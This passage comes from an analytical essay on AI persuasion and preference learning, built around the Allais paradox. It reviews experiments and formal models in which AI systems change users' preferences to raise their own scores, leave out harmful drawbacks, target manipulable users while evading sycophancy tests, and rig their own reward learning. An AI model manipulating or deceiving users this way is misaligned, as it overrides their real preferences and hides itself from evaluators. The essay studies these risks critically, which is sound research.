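| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Of those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. The debaters included four world champions, had spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could earn performance bonuses. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they studied what the AI would have written in their place, did not make them significantly more persuasive.

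The advantage most likely comes from the amount of material. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

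An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also pointed in this direction. The researchers randomly assigned persuasion instructions to AI models, counted the claims each instruction produced, and related the average number of claims to people's attitudes after the conversation. According to Wise and colleagues' summary, instructions asking for a lot of information worked best. Extra training and the choice of instructions mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual, and some of the strongest effects were still present weeks later. Random assignment rules out the explanation that easily persuaded people drew more claims out of the AI. It doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's attitudes, since an instruction can also change the tone and structure of a conversation.

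Writing a lot is not enough on its own to change people's choices. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the AI system wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers but did not change average donations. It mostly supported what people already planned to do.

People did not seem to be checking the factual claims that persuaded them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a given person cares about, or people may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. If the third explanation is right, people would be deferring to an impression of expertise,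 even though everything they read was presented as a reason.

The fourth experiment used real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. People gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

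Incentives alone therefore don't protect choices from AI persuasion. The obvious difference from the experiment with the £97 lottery is the explicit instruction to raise money. The conversations were also more than twice as long, and people were giving away £1 they already had rather than part of a prize they would probably never win.

### How long the changes last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. The 2,782 people from the first three experiments who returned had talked to their partners 5 to 10 months earlier, most about 10.

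| Effect on attitudes, among people who returned | Right after | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

Of the two remaining effects, only the AI's was statistically significant. In the donation experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they used the same statistical models as before.

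They argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That is a good argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but not for the other 11 (about 85% of the original effect), which could have been politeness, or real changes of mind that people forgot or reconsidered. This doubt applies less to the AI's advantage over humans, because people had much the same reason to please the researchers whichever partner they had.

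Changes in factual beliefs may last longer. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded significantly after two months. One possible reason is that a person who learns that a piece of evidence is false has a definite fact to remember, while a person who changes how much she likes a policy or a gamble may not.

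The best evidence on how long changes in choices about risk last comes from the Cornell retirement experiment, which didn't use an AI system. When the students returned for the second session, about two-thirds of the first session's gain in consistency remained. This suggests that revisions people make after seeing an inconsistency can last, but the software never recommended an answer, so the result may not apply to revisions made after persuasion. An AI system that records someone's choices at the end of a persuasive conversation and uses them for years could be acting on preferences the person held only briefly.

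### From moral and political opinions to gambles

None of these experiments had an AI system argue for the independence axiom and then asked participants to make the Allais choices again, so the size of the effect on choices between gambles can only be inferred. There are reasons to expect it to be either smaller or larger than in politics.

An AI system may be less persuasive about the axioms of choice than about political issues, mainly because it has few facts to cite. An AI system that argues about immigration or health policy can produce dozens of statistics. The case for the independence axiom is a single short argument, and most of what an AI system could add would be examples and restatements. If its advantage comes from the number of claims it makes, it might do little better than a person who explains Savage's table clearly.

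The wish to look good may also be weaker in choices between gambles than in choices about charity. Refusing to give to charity in front of an adviser can be embarrassing, but hardly anyone cares whether a stranger prefers S' or R'. Still, people do go along with rules about gambles for poor reasons, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants did with the control axiom.

But many people have no firm view about unfamiliar gambles. The political results are shifts on a 100-point scale, and a 13-point shift changes someone's side only if she starts within 13 points of the midpoint. Someone who finds S' and R' almost equally attractive starts near the midpoint, so a slight push could reverse her choice. A preference learner would record only the reversal, and might treat it as clear evidence of her attitude to risk.

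People could also defer more to an AI system because the problem looks like mathematics. If the system tells someone that her two choices break the independence axiom, it is right, and she can sensibly take its word for it. If it adds that she should therefore change her answer to Problem 2 rather than Problem 1, it has moved from a fact about the axiom to advice about her tastes, on which it has no special knowledge. The two statements can easily come in the same sentence, and a person who has just checked the first may accept the second along with it.

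The work on moral advice suggests an experiment. One group of people who chose SR' would hear Savage's full argument from an AI system, and another would hear only that the system recommends SS'. If the same share of each group switched to SS', Savage's argument would have had no more effect than the recommendation alone.

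## What a system can infer from choices it helped to revise

A preference learner's data can mislead it even if it is trained only to predict what each user wants and earns no reward for changing anyone's mind. This is because users made the choices it learns from after seeing arguments that somebody selected.

### Convinced or pliable

A user first chooses SR', then reads Savage's argument and switches to SS'. She may be convinced, having understood the argument and now wanting her choices to satisfy the independence axiom. Or she may be pliable and go along with whatever argument she heard last.

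Bayes' rule describes how the learner should update its odds that she is convinced:

new odds = old odds × P(choice | convinced) / P(choice | pliable).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the learner starts at even odds. Both kinds of user comply after Savage's argument, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay even. Nine more arguments for the axiom, each followed by a compliant answer, would also leave the odds even. The ten answers would give the learner no evidence about whether the user is convinced, even though their agreement looks like strong evidence.

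An argument for the other side can move the odds. Suppose the system next shows her Allais's case for security, and that 90% of convinced users keep SS' but only 20% of pliable ones do. (These percentages are made up.)

| After Allais's argument | P if convinced | P if pliable | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps SS' | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| She goes back to SR' | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 11% |

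This works only if there are just two kinds of user. Someone who is bored or doesn't want to look fickle will also keep SS' and seem convinced. A careful person who has never met Allais's argument may think it better than Savage's and return to SR' for a good reason, and the system will label her pliable. To distinguish her from someone who follows any argument, the system would need an argument with no merit, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck needed control axioms. That argument would have to look respectable, since the absurd reasons that Landes and colleagues gave people pushed them the other way.

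Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which one succeeds most often. A biased user sometimes misreads the outcome. If an option succeeds 40% of the time and she mistakes half of its failures for successes, it appears to her to succeed 70% of the time. She then chooses exactly as an accurate user with the same initial beliefs would if the option really succeeded 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the true success rates can't tell the two users apart. In simulations, statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than chance.

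The researchers then let the observer force an option to fail repeatedly. An accurate user gives up on the option, but a user with confirmation bias keeps choosing it, because she discounts failures more the surer she already is. In one simulation, 16 forced failures separated the two almost completely. But the same test can miss a different bias, in which a user overlooks some successes but reads every failure correctly. Biechy and colleagues tested no human users, and they say real systems should never fabricate outcomes. Showing someone an opposing argument is a milder intervention, because the argument can be honest.

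### One population, two self-confirming policies

The problem gets worse when the learner's conclusions determine what later users see. A system might argue, in each round, for whichever side most revised choices favoured in the round before. On the figures calculated earlier from the Osnabrück experiment, 81% of people end up complying with the axiom if the system starts by giving Savage's argument to the violators, so it carries on arguing for Savage. If it starts by giving Allais's argument to the compliers, 37% end up complying, so it carries on arguing for Allais. Two copies of the system that started with different arguments could serve the same population for years and each build up a long record in favour of the side it started with.

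This depends on four assumptions:

- Every round brings new users with the same mix of first choices.
- The system argues only with people who disagree with its current side.
- People who read no argument repeat their first choices.
- The system counts the revised choices without allowing for its own part in them.

The loop's outcome depends on an assumption about people who read no argument, which the Osnabrück data cannot confirm. A majority of the 147 participants is 74, and 54 still comply under Allais's argument. If at least 20 of the 60 violators would have moved into compliance just from being asked again, the system would see a majority for the axiom, switch to Savage's argument and stay there. Nobody knows whether the true number is that high. The policy that starts with Savage is much harder to overturn, because at least 46 of the 87 compliers would have to drift into violation,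 and the direction of the changes in Osnabrück suggested a number nearer four.

Chance can also break the loop if the rounds are small. With ten users per round, a system arguing for Allais has about a 12% chance in each round that six or more people will comply, so it would switch sides after about nine rounds on average. A system arguing for Savage has only a 0.5% chance that four or fewer will comply, so it would last about 200 rounds. The system settles on Savage because 81% is further from one half than 37% is, but an observer might think it had tried both arguments and found the better one.

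Keeping a log of the arguments would help, but not by itself. Suppose a share θ of users would comply without any argument and Savage's argument wins over a share k of the rest. The system observes

θ + (1 − θ)k = 0.81.

That equation holds if 59% would comply anyway and the argument persuades 53% of the others, but also if 30% would comply anyway and it persuades 73% of the others. A system that had also recorded everyone's first choices could estimate θ and detect that both policies started from 59%.

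### Checking only the violators

An assistant that looks for inconsistencies and raises them with the user seems neutral, but it produces rising agreement with its rule almost whatever its users think. Let q be the share of people who comply at first, and r the share of violators who comply after the assistant raises the conflict. If the assistant leaves compliers alone and keeps their answers on file, the recorded share becomes

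q + (1 − q)r,

which can never be lower than q.

Compliance can rise even if people revise their choices without thinking. If the Osnabrück violators had tossed a coin to decide whether to comply, recorded compliance would have risen from 59% to 80%, almost the same as the 81% with Savage's argument. If the review were repeated and 53% of the remaining violators switched to complying each time, compliance would rise from 81% to 91% and then 96%, although those who still don't comply after a review are probably harder to persuade.

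The same procedure would work for a bad rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants revised their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as they did to fit independence, so an assistant that checked only for violations of the opposite rule would have reported growing agreement with that rule.

One-sided review distorts the record even when every revision corrects a real slip. A person who prefers SS' but clicks SR' by accident gets a chance to fix it, while a person who makes the opposite mistake passes the check, and the system records that mistake as her considered view.

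### How learners allow for human error

Preference learners usually make some allowance for mistakes. A standard assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. For two gambles,

P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the safer gamble's lead in expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost never slips.

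Allais's problems are a hard case for this model. The lead d is the same in both problems, 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5). A noisy expected utility maximizer with the same β in both problems therefore picks the safer option with the same probability, p, each time. If her slips are independent,

P(SR') = P(RS') = p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4.

Noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. It would make violations in the two directions equally common, with neither exceeding a quarter of the population, even if tastes differ from person to person. Slovic and Tversky found 59% at SR', which is more than a quarter, and the split between SR' and RS' after the Osnabrück arguments was 50 to 11, which is far from equal.

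A learner that assumes it anyway will draw strong conclusions from a revision. Suppose it starts with even odds that a user is cautious, choosing the safe option each time with probability p = 0.8, or bold, with p = 0.2. Her first choices, SR', have a probability of 0.16 under either description, so the odds stay even. If she revises them to SS', the probabilities are 0.64 if she is cautious and 0.04 if she is bold, and a learner that replaces her old choices with the new ones puts the odds at 16 to 1 that she is cautious. It reaches those odds from one changed answer, whether she changed it from conviction, deference or politeness.

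The designers could assume a lower β for choices that follow an argument. Existing methods in RLHF, the training of AI models on human feedback, make similar adjustments based on the type of feedback or the expertise of the person giving it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that these methods discount every answer given in a biased situation, including answers from people who avoided the bias. A lower β after Savage's argument would have the same defect, since it would discount people who thought the argument through as heavily as people who merely gave in.

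Other learners assume a specific bias and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. For example, a learner could assume that people give extra weight to certainty, and SR' would then fit without any slip. Even with the correct form of bias, a learner may not be able to recover the preferences completely. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out how much of a person's preferences a learner can recover under such models, including hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

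Inference is also limited because people who revise their choices are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers somebody whose average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero. Without further assumptions, an observer can infer which action she prefers in each situation but nothing general about the rest of her preferences. In Allais's problems, the observer would learn which option she prefers in each pair but not the ratio of u(5) to u(1), which it needs for other investments. Assuming something close to noisy rationality would let it infer more, but would bring back the problem with SR'.

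### Why more choices do not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner cannot discover which of a person's choices were mistakes, however much data it has. The paper explains behaviour by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always pick a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of what the person wants.

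Someone who always answers SR' could therefore be any of these people:

- She is cautious and makes a mistake in Problem 2.
- She is bold and makes a mistake in Problem 1.
- She values security near certainty, as Allais did, and makes no mistake.
- She wants nothing at all and answers SR' mechanically.
- She wants precisely to give the answers she gives.
- She hates those answers and always picks what she likes least.

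The last three are silly, but the paper's main argument is that a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) doesn't eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Once a program describes what a person does, it takes very little more code to add that she wants to do exactly that. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, so it will probably be longer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also barely changes the length, so we cannot use simplicity even to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

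This part of the argument is less secure than the short proof because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language and relies on the plausible conjecture that sensible explanations are long. Preference learning is still possible, but designers have to supply what the paper calls normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Assuming that people prefer more money to less rules out the three silly explanations, but not the first three, which are the ones that Savage and Allais disagreed about.

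If the system asks the user which of her answers was the mistake, it can't treat her reply as a neutral assumption from outside the procedure, because a person's judgment of her own rationality depends on how the question is presented. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment as a reason for caution, because some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after reading an argument.

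An appendix to the paper describes a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and infers that they really like it. The sales could mean either that the buyers now want the product and are acting rationally, or that their wants are unchanged and the advertisement overrode them. A move to SS' after Savage's argument has the same two possible explanations, and the choice alone is not evidence for one over the other.

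### Systems that elicit preferences through dialogue

Developers are already building systems that help people work out their preferences in conversation. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help users construct preferences as well as elicit them. Its prompt instructs an agent to do this before searching a catalogue. The prompt distinguishes three kinds of preference: those already settled, those a user can form by seeing examples, and those that require knowledge of the subject. It treats confident, direct answers as a sign that a preference is settled. This test is doubtful, because the philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman they had stable opinions were no more resistant to order effects than the rest.

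Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system of this kind on 30 people. Twenty-one judged whether an agent picking apples in a small grid world behaved respectfully towards its neighbours, and the other nine decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features mattered to her, suggested others she might consider, and asked for her response. After another round on examples the system was uncertain about, a language model used the whole conversation to predict her judgements of new cases.

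The predictions were right 68% of the time for respectful behaviour, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue (p = 0.002). For the dilemmas, the figures were 65% and 53% (p = 0.05). Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps a system learn individual values.

The system's influence on participants could explain part of the improvement. Five of the 21 people in the first study said in interviews that the system's suggestions made them reconsider or revise their idea of respect. They labelled the test cases only after the dialogue, so a model that had read the suggestions had an advantage in predicting labels the suggestions had shaped. The system records its suggestions, but Blair and colleagues report no test labels from before the dialogue and describe no randomization of the suggestions, so their data can't separate discovering a person's values from changing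 them.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing investment portfolios, a task closer to Allais's problems. The system keeps estimates of what the user cares about, such as risk and fees, and updates them with a version of the noisy-choice model. It logs every response, but it selects questions mainly by how much they should reduce the uncertainty in its estimates, given the answers so far, rather than at random. Some questions come from a search for portfolios that rank highly for the user but break a rule she has stated. This resembles one-sided review, because the system asks no such question when her rules and her ranking agree.

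In tests, GUIDE's recommendations became nearly optimal within about five questions. The investors, however, were simulated by another language model and had fixed, hidden preferences. The tests can therefore show how quickly GUIDE finds existing preferences, but not whether its dialogue could change what an investor wants. Tiwari and colleagues call for studies with human users, including comparisons of how different policies for selecting questions influence the preferences people express.

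*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that comes closer to keeping the record a learner would need. It asks people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away, and again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 of them (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence of a general decline, because only eight people took part and trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change.

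People using the BITE extension rated advice rather than revising choices between gambles, and the study does not describe randomizing what the chatbot told them. Still, BITE keeps both the early and the late rating, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues leave open which is correct. A preference learner acting on these ratings would have to decide which one to use, and it could not do so from the ratings alone.

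## Incentives to change the user instead of learning from them

The errors in the last section arise even when a system has no incentive to change anyone's mind. But developers often score systems on measures that depend on the user's reaction, such as how well the system predicts her choices or how highly she rates its answers. A system can raise such a score by learning about her or by changing her.

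### Right about 59% of people, or 81%

Suppose a system uses the independence axiom to predict each person's answer to Problem 2 from her answer to Problem 1. If she took the safer option the first time, it predicts that she will take the safer option again. On the first choices in Osnabrück, this rule would have been correct for the 59% who complied with the axiom. If the system gave Savage's argument to the violators and then applied the same rule to everyone's latest choices, it would be correct for 81%, according to the earlier calculation and its assumption about people who read no argument.

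The system has learned nothing new about people. To do as well without arguing, it would have to identify 32 of the 60 violators in advance without misclassifying any compliers, which is much harder than showing people a paragraph of text.

This way of scoring also favours Savage over Allais, only because Savage's argument leaves these particular people easier to predict. If the system gave the compliers Allais's argument instead and switched to predicting violations, it would be right 63% of the time, which is slightly better than 59% but much worse than the 81% it gets with Savage's argument. The system also gets as much credit for people who merely deferred as for people it convinced.

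### Systems that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A news recommender can do this by changing its readers' tastes or by attracting different readers and losing others. The prediction system above could change who its users are by annoying violators until they left. If all 60 violators left, its predictions would be right for everyone who remained.

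Not all such shifts are bad. A collision warning is meant to make its own forecast false by getting the driver to brake. The concern is with shifts the designers did not intend. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if causing the shift would raise the learner's score, and "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough training. For a model trained once on stored first choices, the incentive is absent because the model cannot alter those choices. If the model keeps talking to people and learning from them, the incentive is present, but it may not be revealed as long as training rewards each prediction separately.

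One test for such incentives is a game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The training rewards only the current round, so the learner should always defect. If it cooperates, it has begun to give up points now for better conditions later, much as a system does when it spends time persuading a user.

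Ordinary learners almost always defected. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, often led to cooperation when the population was large. Each learner was trained only on the current round, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when learners were selected for copying. Another algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs even without this selection, because its current move usually matched its previous one and it attributed the benefits of both to the current move.

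A company could recreate the selection effect with an ordinary product test, without anyone asking for a persuasive assistant. It might train several versions of an assistant only to predict the user's next answer, keep the version that predicted best over a month, and end up with one that happened to argue for Savage's axioms.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests shifted faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so tests on a less accurate version might miss it. But the researchers assumed that people grow more interested in whatever topic they see at the top of the page, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit such influence where it exists, but not how far real readers' interests would shift.

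### Steering what the system learns

A system that infers a person's goals and then earns rewards for meeting them can gain by steering the inference towards easy goals. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy, so the child would get 10 points for succeeding at it, but only 1 for succeeding at the doctor's.

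| What the child believes before asking | What kind of learning this is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable: asking reveals a fact that the child cannot change |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | Unriggable but influenceable: the choice of parent can change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable: the child picks the goal by picking whom to ask |

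In the formal version, P(R | h) is the probability that the learning process gives to goal R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the history only supplies evidence about the environment, μ, and the environment settles how likely each goal is:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

It is unriggable if the average goal that the system can expect to learn,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

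is always the same whatever policy π the system follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are still open to influence.

Guided reflection on the Allais problems may well be riggable. As described earlier, a guide can lead a willing user from SR' to either SS' or RR' by choosing which of her answers to treat as settled. Suppose a system knows this, takes her revised choices at face value, and gets good ratings more easily from cautious clients. It can then choose her attitude to risk by choosing which question to ask. Armstrong and colleagues think a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system is running, and a user who is free to reconsider can modify it at any time.

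Riggable learning can lead a system to take actions that are worse by every goal it might learn. If the child lost an extra point for asking the mother under either goal, the child would still ask her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. A system may also avoid asking at all. In one simulation, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided them and collected the banker's money. While it remained uncertain, it valued the money at half of 10 points, which left 4.9 after a small penalty for moving. By the goal it would have learned, the result was worth −0.1. An assistant might likewise not mention a user's inconsistency if raising it would probably make the user harder to please.

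Making a process unriggable does not remove every problem. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black according to a coin toss and earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule to earn the point if the other side wins. It gains by doing so, since losing on purpose is easier than winning. The chance that its goal is a win for white remains 50% either way, so an auditor who looked only at averages would miss the reversal.

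### When the user's preferences really change

In the career example, the parents' views stay fixed and the child only chooses which one to hear. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the case in which a person comes to want something else. Their model has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which cover her preferences, beliefs and emotions
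- the actions, a, that the system can take
- a transition rule, T(s', θ' | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state, which measures how good a step seems to someone in that state.

Standard models of this kind have no θ and only one reward function. Here, an action such as presenting Savage's argument can change how the person values everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues say a system influences her if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. When no policy is best by all the preferences she might come to have, the designers must decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

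| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at that moment | Rewards the system for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it gives even freer rein to influence |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or leave her miserable with what she once wanted |
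| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers at that moment, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Privileged | Those the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose them, and pursuing them may still change her |
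| Unambiguous desirability | All those she might have, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Inaction is hard to define for a guide, because once a conversation has started, keeping quiet about Allais's case for security can also affect the outcome.

### Three objectives and one Allais chooser

Take a user who chose SR'. A system will make ten choices like Problem 2 on her behalf, and may first persuade her with Savage's argument. She rates each choice from 0 to 10. At first she gives R' a 6 and S' a 4. Once persuaded, she would give R' a 2 and S' an 8. She dislikes being argued with, which costs 5 points by her original preferences, but afterwards she no longer minds. (All these numbers are invented.)

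| Objective | Leave her alone and choose R' | Persuade her and choose S' |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 60 | 35 |
| Real-time reward | 60 | 75 |
| Final reward | 60 | 80 |

Under final reward, persuading her earns the system more reward even if it makes only one choice, because her objection to the argument has disappeared by the time it would be counted. Under real-time reward, persuading her earns more if the system makes at least three choices, since 8n − 5 exceeds 6n once n is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate the first step (−100) but enjoy each later one (+100), so a system that maximizes real-time reward converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead. They also prove, more generally, that if a single irreversible change in someone's preferences would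 raise the long-run average of real-time reward, then causing it is optimal for any system that plans far enough ahead.

Initial reward seems safer because the system does best to leave her preferences alone at first, but it can give the system a reason to change them if she later revises them herself. Suppose she reads Savage on her own a month later and switches to SS'. By her initial preferences, R' is still 2 points better than S', so the system goes on choosing R' against her wishes. If she can overrule it, the system gains by using Allais's argument to persuade her to switch back, provided that the argument also takes 5 points off its reward and at least three choices remain. It would do this even if her first answer had been a slip.

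Maximizing a person's initial reward can also make him unhappy while giving him what he asked for. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it.

A weakness of the comparison with the Allais chooser is that it adds up ratings from before and after she changed her mind. Her choices show which gamble she prefers at each time, but not whether an 8 after persuasion is better than a 6 before it, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we subtract 3 points from both of her later ratings, her choices stay the same, but the totals for persuading her fall to 45 under real-time reward and 50 under final reward, and both objectives now favour leaving her alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge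 that their conspiracy example also depends on the numbers they chose. In practice, developers who use star ratings or thumbs-up buttons treat everyone's ratings as comparable, so an argument that makes users more generous raters will look like one that makes them better off.

According to Carroll and colleagues, existing training methods already resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Standard RLHF comes close to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it and may have been swayed by it. These comparisons are loose, and the model uses toy examples and no human data. It also assumes that designers know every preference a person might come to have. In practice they would not, and choosing an objective would still be a problem if they did.

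### Models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would learn to influence people if training rewarded only approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Another language model played the users and rated the answers thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained Llama on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

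In the setting closest to guided reflection, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the harmful action far more often. A guide that never mentions Allais's case for security also steers people by omission. The researchers admit, however, that the simulated setting is unrealistic.

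In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans. When only 2% of them rewarded it, the model learned to recognise that 2% from details about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, then showed no difference between this model and the original. In a group the size of the Osnabrück sample, 2% is three people, too few to noticeably change an average.

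These conversations lasted only one or two turns. In runs with up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about systems that change a user's tastes over months. This limitation matters less for the Allais example, which needs only one exchange.

No real users took part either. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Those evaluators were judging facts and computer code, and the models changed what the evaluators believed about an answer, not what they wanted.

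### Sycophancy in current models

Research from 2026 has focused on sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant would approve of SR', while the prediction system described at the start of this section would argue against it. A score that depends on how the user reacts can produce both behaviours.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on feedback makes a model more sycophantic. Let p be the share of its answers that endorse the user's stated belief before this training. For a simple yes-or-no measure of agreement, their result means that p initially changes in proportion to

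p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing answers − average reward for other answers).

If answers that agree with the user earn any more reward on average than answers that don't, training pushes the model towards agreement, even if people usually had good reasons for preferring the answers that agreed.

The gap seems to be small in practice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements that developers can use for training. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in another favoured the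 less agreeable one by 2.3 points. So the direction of the incentive can depend on who gives the feedback and what the developers ask them to judge. The researchers did not train a model on these judgements, so the effect on a trained model remains theoretical.

They did train a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose instructions emphasized either values such as supportiveness and social harmony or the opposites. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the instructions emphasized the value and in 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps, but by the end, emphasizing the value led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. This is good experimental evidence that training can amplify a slight bias in the score. But the researchers had picked these values because they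 seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and a random set of 20 gave mixed results.

Training on feedback may also strengthen an existing tendency toward sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which compares 13 models from before and after such training, notes that earlier evidence conflicts. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later test of OpenAI's models of that kind did not find it.

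All these tests measure what a model writes, and nobody's preferences change during them. The earlier persuasion experiments showed that AI systems can change real people's attitudes when instructed to. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to influence simulated people without being told to. These results and the formal models suggest that a system interacting with real users would learn, from their reactions, to change what they want, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

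An assistant's memory of a user can also affect how readily it agrees with her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before her message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

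An assistant that behaved like this could make its own influence last. If it persuaded a user to choose SS' and then recorded in its memory that she was a cautious investor, it might be less likely to question her caution later. If she also sounded sure of herself, it would be even less likely to present the opposing arguments.

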